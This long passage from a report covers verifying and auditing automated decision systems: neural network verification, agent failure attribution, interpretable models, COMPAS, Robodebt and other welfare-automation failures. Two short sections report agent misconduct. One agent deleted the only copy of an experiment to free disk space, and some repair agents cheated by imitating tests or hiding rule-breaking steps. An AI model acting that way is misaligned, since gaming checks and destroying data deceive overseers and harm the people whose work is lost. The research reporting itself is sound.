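The value of y is always 0. The simplest form of bound propagation, however, records only the lowest and highest value that each term can take. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the method calculates a minimum of 0 − 1 and a maximum of 1 − 0, which puts y in the range [−1, 1]. These bounds are loose because the method ignores that both terms come from the same x, so one can't be 0 while the other is 1. Loose bounds are safe, since they always contain the true answer and never lead to a false proof. But they grow looser with each layer of a network, and a verifier may be unable to prove a property that is true.

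Better methods describe each term by straight lines in x. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so y = x − x = 0 and the bound is exact. It gets harder if x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, because ReLU bends at zero and no single line fits it. Over that range it stays below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line x/2, so y can be at most:

(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

By the same reasoning, y is at least −1/2. That range is half as wide as [−1, 1] but still too wide. The verifier can split the problem at zero. When x is negative both terms are 0, and when x is positive both are x, so y is exactly 0 in each half. Splitting is eventually enough to answer any question about a network of this type. In the worst case, though, the number of pieces doubles with every ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive, and even a small network may have 300 of them.

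Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, came first among the seven tools in the final ranking. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that it won again against 12 others, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that broke it in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had built it in two months by having Anthropic's language model, Claude, write the code.

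The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, so verification is no longer limited to toy networks. The 94% still overstates what the field can do. Almost a third of the problems involved networks with about 4,000 parameters, and the competitors voted on which sets of problems to include in the main track. The properties checked for the large image networks were also narrow. A typical one is that a particular picture keeps its label when its pixels change slightly, and proving this for one picture does not prove it for others.

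Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. One set of verification problems used networks trained this way to classify small photographs. When the property being verified allowed fairly large changes to the pixels, one of these networks labelled 57% of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify the answer for only 35%.

Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools produced at least one answer that was wrong or lacked valid evidence. The winner produced one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool produced 94. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

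### What a proof leaves open

Engineers can already write proofs of this kind for conventional software, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects language models to make them much more common. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

An engineer might prove that a conventional program never reads past the end of a list, a property that programmers agree on and can define exactly. Nobody has an equivalent definition of a correct fraud flag, and a verifier can prove that a model meets a property only after someone has defined it.

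The same is true of fairness, although engineers can write down some candidate properties. One verifier in the 2026 competition, NNV, can handle certain fairness properties. The competition's new file format can also express properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as the requirement that a lower income never reduces a benefit. An engineer could use these methods to prove that a fraud score never changes when only the claimant's nationality changes. But any model that leaves nationality out of its features meets that property automatically, and it could still flag foreign nationals more often through features that correlate with nationality, such as how recently someone moved to their address.

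The office might prefer to require that the model wrongly flag applicants of each nationality at the same rate. That rate depends on who applies as well as on the network, so nobody can prove it is equal from the weights alone. Which of these requirements counts as fair is a policy decision, and proving the wrong one could give the office unwarranted confidence.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

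A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. An agent reviewing a benefit claim might open the file, read the bank statements, check the address records and write a recommendation. If the recommendation is wrong, an engineer has to find the step that caused it. Reading long records of an agent's steps by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using other language models to find the error.

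Accuracy has improved, but it is still low. When Who&When, the best-known test for this task, appeared in 2025, the reported accuracies were 25.5% on its short runs and 8.8% on its long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on the same test. The best identified the right step in 52% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and another model did so in 39% of the long runs, which average 29. The 39% figure is rough because the scores imply that there were only 28 long runs. For agents that also handle images, *Fine-MFA* (2026) reports that the best system scored 39 out of 100 for locating the original error and did far worse at tracing how the error spread from step to step.

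Mistakes are harder still to find in longer runs from realistic work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps. The best of six large models, some since replaced by their developers, found it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the runs in which an agent operated a computer. After a first mistake, the agents recovered in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. In some runs that passed their final test, the agent had done serious damage, in one case deleting the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

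These low scores probably don't reflect a fixed limit. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on the marked runs, and it located mistakes better than the large ones. When it chose among several attempts by the same agent, the success rate on one set of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, though the gains on two other sets were only about three points. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) raised accuracy from 2–4% to about 30% by replacing a single question to a model with a structured diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues found that a model may contain information that its answer leaves out. One small model named the right step in 13% of short runs when they asked it directly, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found it in 48%. An engineer needs white-box access to read that activity.

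It is less clear what the scores measure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most of the failures were agents giving up, and these were labelled as errors at the end of the run. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 66 had a step after which success was impossible. The rest may have no single step responsible for the failure. Several published methods do beat this kind of rule on other data, so their accuracy sometimes reflects real skill, but an accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the rule's score.

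### Repair by automated trial and error

AI agents have also begun to repair models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced political bias and two other faults in language models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of failure that existing tests can measure, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and social bias (letting a person's demographic group influence what the model writes). The models repaired were small, with about two to seven billion parameters.

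For each failure, five agents based on Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five tests, so it fell to zero if any test showed no improvement. An agent that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The system also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability.

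Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, reports that the agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs and excluded those runs. In some, an agent had built training data to imitate the test, and in others it had hidden a step that broke the rules.

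The agents kept changing the training until the scores improved, without looking for the cause of a failure. This is a practical way to deal with entanglement, because measuring everything again after each change shows whether the change has damaged something else, but it works only for what somebody measures. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have weakened abilities outside the three tests, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

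To repair its fraud model this way, the benefits office would need several independent measures of wrongful flags. It would have to build them by investigating randomly selected claims, including thousands that the model classifies as safe.

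## The view that serious decisions should use only models people can read

Testing a benefits office's model can show how often it is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular claimant. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants models for serious decisions to be simple enough for people to check the calculation. Many organisations instead keep an unreadable model and add an explanation afterwards. Rudin argues against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

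### Why an explanation can be wrong

Rudin is mainly concerned with explanations that are simpler models imitating the original. Rudin argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, the office could use the simpler model instead. If the two models agree for 90% of claimants, the other 10% get an explanation based on a calculation that would have given them a different answer, and they are not told that this has happened.

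Even an imitation that always gives the same answers as the original model may use different information to reach them. Suppose the fraud model uses house moves but not nationality, and foreign nationals move more often. An imitation based on nationality could reproduce most of the scores, and the office would then give claimants a false reason for them.

An explanation is also a second model, so engineers have two models to debug instead of one. And it may not help a decision-maker who has information the model didn't use. Rudin says that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, doesn't factor in how serious the current charge is. A judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it.

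The argument is weaker against statements such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan". The lender can run the model again and confirm that this is exactly true. Rudin objects that such a statement still doesn't show how to combine the model's score with outside information.

### A readable model and how to correct it

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction.

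1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like something a police officer might have written, but it is a learned model. An algorithm called CORELS chose the rules from records in Broward County, Florida, by looking for the list with the lowest value of:

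share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Each rule adds λ to a list's score, and the algorithm looks for the list with the lowest score. If λ is 0.005, a new rule has to correct at least one case in 200 to be worth adding. Suppose a three-rule list gets 34% of cases wrong and a ten-rule list gets 32% wrong. The first scores 0.34 + (3 × 0.005) = 0.355 and the second scores 0.32 + (10 × 0.005) = 0.37, so the algorithm chooses the shorter list. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can rule out most of them by proving that they cannot have the lowest score. It found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

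Suppose a clerk records two prior offences for a 22-year-old man who has only one. The second rule then applies, so the list predicts arrest. The man can see which number led to the prediction and produce the correct record, and anyone can then confirm that no rule applies to him.

Mistakes like the clerk's are more common when a model needs more data. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 entries. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of completed forms contain a mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three entries. But one wrong entry out of 130 may barely change the score, while one out of three can reverse the prediction.

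A reviewer can also correct the rules. The first rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those who have never committed an offence. Adding "and has at least one prior offence" would change the prediction only for men of that age with no record. Retraining a neural network to fix the same problem could also change its predictions for other people. The reviewer should still measure the edited list's accuracy on held-out cases, since it is no longer the list that the algorithm found to be best.

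### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin's explanation of how three rules could compete with a large model starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues treated this as a hazard. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set contains the models in some broad class that perform about as well as the best one.

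Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give an example from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO had released data on borrowers for a competition to explain unreadable models, because the organisers assumed that no readable model would be accurate enough. These are some of the results for predicting who would default on a loan:

| Model | Accuracy on held-out cases |
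|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model, which is readable | 73.8% |

The results varied by about two percentage points between held-out samples, so the order means little. A single decision tree with seven end points also reached about 72%.

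The mathematical argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same predictions. The small neighbourhood of similar models around each model therefore contains a simple one. If four of these neighbourhoods fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best. A larger set has room for more neighbourhoods, so it must contain more simple models.

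Rashomon sets tend to be large when chance plays a big part in the outcome. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends on many events that no file records, which limits how accurate any model can be. A complicated model can fit the chance events in its training data, but that doesn't help it predict outcomes for new people.

The argument doesn't guarantee a simple model for every problem. If the labels follow a complicated rule with no randomness, the Rashomon set can be tiny. An unreadable model's outputs follow such a rule, so a simple model trained to imitate them usually loses accuracy, even when a simple model trained on the real outcomes would not.

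For some kinds of simple model, an office can now list the good candidates instead of relying on theory. A program called TreeFARMS finds every small decision tree that performs nearly as well as the best one. The office could then pick a tree in which, say, an extra house move never lowers the fraud score. Some people's outcomes would still depend on which tree it picked, just as they can depend on the random seed used in training.

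### COMPAS and the simple models that match it

COMPAS dates from the 1990s and belongs to the company Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. It scores risk from 1 to 10, with 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. It had assessed more than a million people by the time Chicago Policy Review published *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*.

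People designed the COMPAS formula, so it is not a learned model in the usual sense. Its documentation describes a weighted sum of the defendant's age, their age at first arrest and several "subscales" that summarise groups of questions. Rudin points out that people could read the formula if the company published it.

Because the company keeps the weights secret, outsiders have had to guess them. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested the documentation's claim that the score changes with age in a straight line. They looked at people with no known criminal history, who should have the lowest possible scores for their age. Those scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. If the reconstruction is right, the documentation is misleading, and analyses that assumed a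 straight line, including part of the news organisation ProPublica's disputed study of racial bias, are based on a false assumption. The researchers couldn't confirm their reconstruction because they had neither the weights nor many of the defendants' answers.

Several studies, all using Broward County records, have tried to match COMPAS with much less information. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did almost as well as COMPAS. They also recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated that experiment and added a logistic regression. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) tested rule lists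 from CORELS on ten held-out samples.

| Who or what made the prediction | Information | Accuracy | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants (Dressel and Farid) | Sex, age, charge, adult and juvenile record | 62% | 65% |
| Online participants told after each answer if they were right (Lin and colleagues) | The same | 64% | 65% |
| Logistic regression (Lin and colleagues) | The same | 68% | 65% |
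| CORELS rule lists | Mainly age and prior offences | 66.5% | 66.0% |

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, the corrections researchers Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues object that the online participants had unfair help, because they saw only relevant facts, learned from immediate feedback and could earn a bonus for accuracy. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with people, but it doesn't affect the simple formulas. They also argue that probation officers use such tools to plan treatment and supervision, and need to know about drug use and employment to do so. Yet the researchers concede that few of these changeable facts count towards the COMPAS risk score. An agency could collect these facts for planning and still use a short formula for risk.

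Matching COMPAS is not a demanding test. In the data that Lin and colleagues used, 48% of people were arrested again, so a program that always predicted no new arrest would be right 52% of the time. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against paying for COMPAS than in favor of readable models in general.

More information can also help. In data from another state, Lin and colleagues added ten facts, including education, employment and substance use, to the original five. Of the people who later returned to prison, their model placed 80% in the riskier half of the group, compared with 74% for the state's existing tool. The model was still a logistic regression, so it was readable, although few judges could memorize it.

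### What readability costs in accuracy

A better test compares readable models with the strongest unreadable ones. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this with a US health survey in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 respondents had had a heart attack. The readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, then adds up the values. Its AUC was 0.8430, against 0.8439 for the best boosted-tree model, which means the boosted-tree model ranked about one more pair of people correctly in every 1,000.

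The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.89, but their models used two features that often follow from heart trouble: a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. Removing these lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than 50 times the gap between the readable model and the best boosted trees.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, however, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report an average AUC of 0.900 for a readable model and 0.917 for four unreadable ones. On average, the unreadable models correctly ranked 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of positive and negative cases, enough to matter in a large programme. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Their readable model gave each feature its own curve, so it could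 not learn, for example, that moving house matters only for self-employed claimants. Decision trees and explainable boosting machines can represent some interactions, so a different readable model might have closed part of the gap.

Newer unreadable models may widen the performance gap over readable ones. *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models, large pre-trained networks that can work on a new table without further training, typically beat boosted trees by two to four percentage points of accuracy. In the heart study, however, the better of two such models reached only 0.8440. It also took more than 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the readable model took a tenth of a second.

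The largest recent study of readable models can't show whether they predict as well as unreadable ones, because it included no unreadable ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no answers, most methods performed about equally well. On the 137 that involved predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a suitable formula clearly beat plain linear models. An organisation that tries only a linear model might therefore conclude too quickly that readability reduces accuracy. The paper's "interpretability tax" refers to extra computing time. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took up to about 100 times as long as the ordinary method.

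These results suggest that readable models often lose little accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful facts, but an organisation has to check whether this holds for its own task. Rudin has proposed two laws that would require it to check. The stricter one would ban an unreadable model from certain serious decisions whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. It would still allow the 0.917 models if no readable model could match them. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces an unreadable model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

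### Images, text and opaque features

The case for readable models is weakest for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with typical parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons are the calculation itself rather than an explanation produced afterwards. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is based on. But a neural network still measures the similarity, so a person who sees that it matched two throats cannot check why.

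Rudin offers no equivalent for text, and Rudin and colleagues accept exceptions where there is no practical way to build a readable model. One compromise would be to use a language model only to extract facts, such as whether a bank statement shows rent from a lodger, and pass them to a readable model. A caseworker could check each fact against the document.

Using only readable models works only if their features are easy to check, and they may not be. The COMPAS formula for violent reoffending has just five terms, but one is a subscale that condenses 12 questions by a method the company hasn't published. The FICO data include a feature called "ExternalRiskEstimate", which appears to be a risk score from somewhere else. A large Rashomon set, meaning many models that predict about equally well, can help because some of them may depend less on such a feature. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled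 ExternalRiskEstimate, the error measure rose by 18% for the boosted trees but only 1% for the readable additive model. A lender could probably drop the feature from the readable model with little increase in error.

### Whether people catch the errors

Readable models are easier to correct only if someone notices that they are wrong. Rudin's main evidence that people do notice comes from a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. By reading the results, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these brought much larger gains. But the team were specialists working on their own model, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a busy caseworker would notice a bad rule.

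The heart study gives some reason to doubt this view. The features included a coronary diagnosis, which anyone could see from its name, yet dozens of earlier studies reported the inflated results. Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the problem by considering where each feature came from before they trained a model.

The researchers also found that, with a single cut-off, the readable model detected only 75.4% of women's past heart attacks, compared with 89.0% of men's. They found this gap by testing each subgroup, and the unreadable boosted trees had almost the same gap. Editing the readable model's curves and starting values reduced it to about one percentage point. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked equally well, as did reweighting the training data, and both of these methods also worked on boosted trees.

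Being able to read the model did help explain why deleting sex from it failed to close the gap. About four points remained, and the model's structure showed that sex had been acting partly in combination with age, general health and smoking.

### Gaming and unfairness

Organisations sometimes keep models secret so that people can't game them, and the Department for Work and Pensions gives this reason for its redactions. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, as when a borrower raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy. This is less convincing for fraud detection, where a claimant who learned that house moves raise the risk score could stop reporting them.

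A readable model can also be unfair. The CORELS rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people, and Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Amsterdam found bias in a readable model for detecting welfare fraud. Part of the problem is that the labels in the Broward records show arrests, not crimes, so even a very short list of rules can repeat any bias in policing.

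Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that it is easier to debate the fairness of a model that everyone can see, though they don't claim that readability makes a model fair. A defence lawyer who reads the three rules can challenge the use of age and sex in court, which is much harder when a company keeps its formula secret.

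## The view that institutions and secrecy cause the harm, not machine learning

A readable model helps people only if they are allowed to read it. Some of the worst documented harm came from simple formulas that anyone could have checked by hand, but officials hid the formulas, made people prove that they owed nothing, and carried on when people complained. A ban on unreadable models would not have stopped Robodebt, for example, because it used a simple formula. Joshua Kroll and others who hold this view conclude that reformers should start with the institutions.

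### Robodebt and the averaging error

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later investigated how this happened, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview.

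Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knew only how much each employer had paid them over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services compared that total with the income the person had declared. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit.

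Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and claims benefit for the second half with no income. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The person was entitled to the full $500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. Averaging gives a different answer:

averaged income = $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

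apparent overpayment = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × $450 = $5,850

The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to $6,435 for someone who declared every fortnight correctly and owes nothing.

If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have placed the $26,000 in the first half of the year and found no debt. Exact dates don't help people whose hours vary. Someone who stays on the benefit while earning $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose one full $500 payment. Averaging the earnings cuts each fortnight's payment by $450, or $900 in total.

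Staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. When a file did not match the tax records, an officer would check it, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, but from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. Automation contributed to the harm because it let the department apply a bad rule about 50 times as fast, without an officer who might have noticed the mistake. But the software learned nothing from data, and a clerk with a calculator could have calculated every debt the same way.

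### Making people prove they owed nothing

Recipients could avoid averaging by proving what they had earned, in some cases five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits.

Many people never saw the notice, because the department sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would come from averaging. Others logged on and confirmed the yearly total, as the letter asked, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

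It was hard to get help. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see that averaging had caused the error.

### Who knew, and what they did

Lawyers identified the legal problem before the scheme began, and others kept raising it for five years.

| Date | Warning | Response |
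|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services were concerned that averaging might not fit the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and a national welfare body described demonstrably wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| Up to mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal set debts aside because averaging could not prove them | The Department of Human Services dealt with those cases and otherwise ignored the decisions, which the tribunal did not publish |
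| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in draft advice that the law did not permit averaging | Officials never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said that averaging could not prove the debt in a case before the Federal Court | The department recalculated that debt as zero, hoping to end the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion | In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone |

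An outside examination also failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found technical problems in April 2017 but concluded that the system raised accurate debts from the information available to it. He had compared the system with the department's business rules and decided not to address in his report whether averaging had a legal basis. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. Disclosing the rules to an auditor was therefore not enough in this case.

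In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough for an official to conclude that a debt existed. In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) conclude that the threat of liability in court achieved what tribunal decisions, press reports, the Ombudsman and a Senate committee had not.

By then people had died. The inquiry found at least three known suicides that resulted from the scheme and was confident there were others, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. The deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but neither department reviewed the scheme in response, Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*.

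In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the refunds and cancelled debts together at $1.751 billion. A first class action added $112 million, but lawyers reopened that settlement after the inquiry uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved another $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation for about 125,000 people (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). That is an average of $3,800 each. The firm that financed the case has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). The payments are due before the end of 2026 and will be tax-free under a planned law (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

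Researchers still disagree about how much the law, the bureaucracy and the technology each contributed to the harm. Carney cites an article by Paul Henman that calls Robodebt "not a techno-failure" and blames the culture of the public service. The inquiry blamed officials too, but it also recommended changes to automated systems. It said departments should explain in plain language how they automate decisions, publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. Carney thinks that reforms since then have made it easier to correct individual mistakes but have done little to prevent another faulty scheme.

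### MiDAS

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $52 million system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraud. According to Government Technology, the system issued fraud findings with no human check from October 2013 to August 2015, in cases dating back to 2007.

As in Australia, many of the false findings came from averaging. The agency had quarterly wage figures, while claimants reported their income weekly. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, and so to have hidden wages while receiving benefits.

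An overpayment is fraud only if the person meant to deceive, and the system had no good evidence of intent. Claimants in a later federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, said the system sent a questionnaire to their online accounts, which many no longer used, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. State law at the time allowed a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a bill for $5,000. The agency could take people's tax refunds to collect the money. The state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the findings and that it had added large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

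The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in this period. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. It reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 it reviewed, and 72% of those reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but almost half of the reviewed findings were still wrong, which supports the view that the main fault was in the rule.

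The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Where the figures were missing, the review showed that the agency had accused people of fraud without adequate evidence, but not necessarily that the claimants had reported every wage correctly.

By August 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed more than 62,000 fraud cases, reversed about 44,000, and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). A class action brought a further $20 million, which a judge approved in January 2024. About 3,000 people were eligible, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), although the agency put the number wrongly accused at about 40,000. The class covered people who had lost money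 without a chance to give their side, and a 2019 state Supreme Court decision had reduced the number who could claim.

### Care hours in Arkansas

In Arkansas the harm came from cuts to home care for disabled and elderly people. Until 2016, nurses used their judgement to decide how many hours of care the state would fund. Under the new method, a nurse asked more than 200 questions, and a formula used some of the answers to place the person in one of about 20 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Researchers had based the groups on data about how much care people used, but the finished formula was a set of rules that an expert could follow.

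Many people lost hours of care even though their health had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. People who asked why got little explanation. After Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, it emerged that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and given hundreds of people the wrong hours as a result. This was an ordinary programming mistake that someone with access to the code could have found by comparing it with the published formula.

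In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the formula on the people who had sued. In 2018 a lower court barred the state from using it at all, because officials had adopted it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments. The lower court did not decide whether the formula allocated care fairly.

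### Grant vetting in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about US$23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. The government uses an automated system to check applicants' bank accounts and government databases, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). One test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, so a loan from a relative or money held for somebody else could count as income.

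Regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the automated result final. Appeals were also online only. The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the group the grant was meant for. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new process, although the totals alone can't show how many of the people who lost the grant still qualified.

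In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026. Gaffley thinks automated decisions can be lawful, but that the authorities must monitor them. Anyone who has borrowed money could have explained what was wrong with the deposit test, but the government had made it hard for such people to be heard.

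### The case for secrecy

Organisations that hide their methods often say that people would cheat if they knew them. For instance, benefits claimants who knew that moving house raised their fraud score might not report a move. They argue that the benefits office would then catch less fraud, and honest claimants would gain nothing from knowing how the score works.

Companies also argue that if competitors could see their methods, they could copy them, and companies would have less reason to spend money on developing better ones. Governments that buy their systems from companies can use the same argument. In *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, Recanati (2024) reports that Serbia's labour ministry repeatedly refused requests for information about its welfare system, and gives this as an example of intellectual property claims keeping such systems secret.

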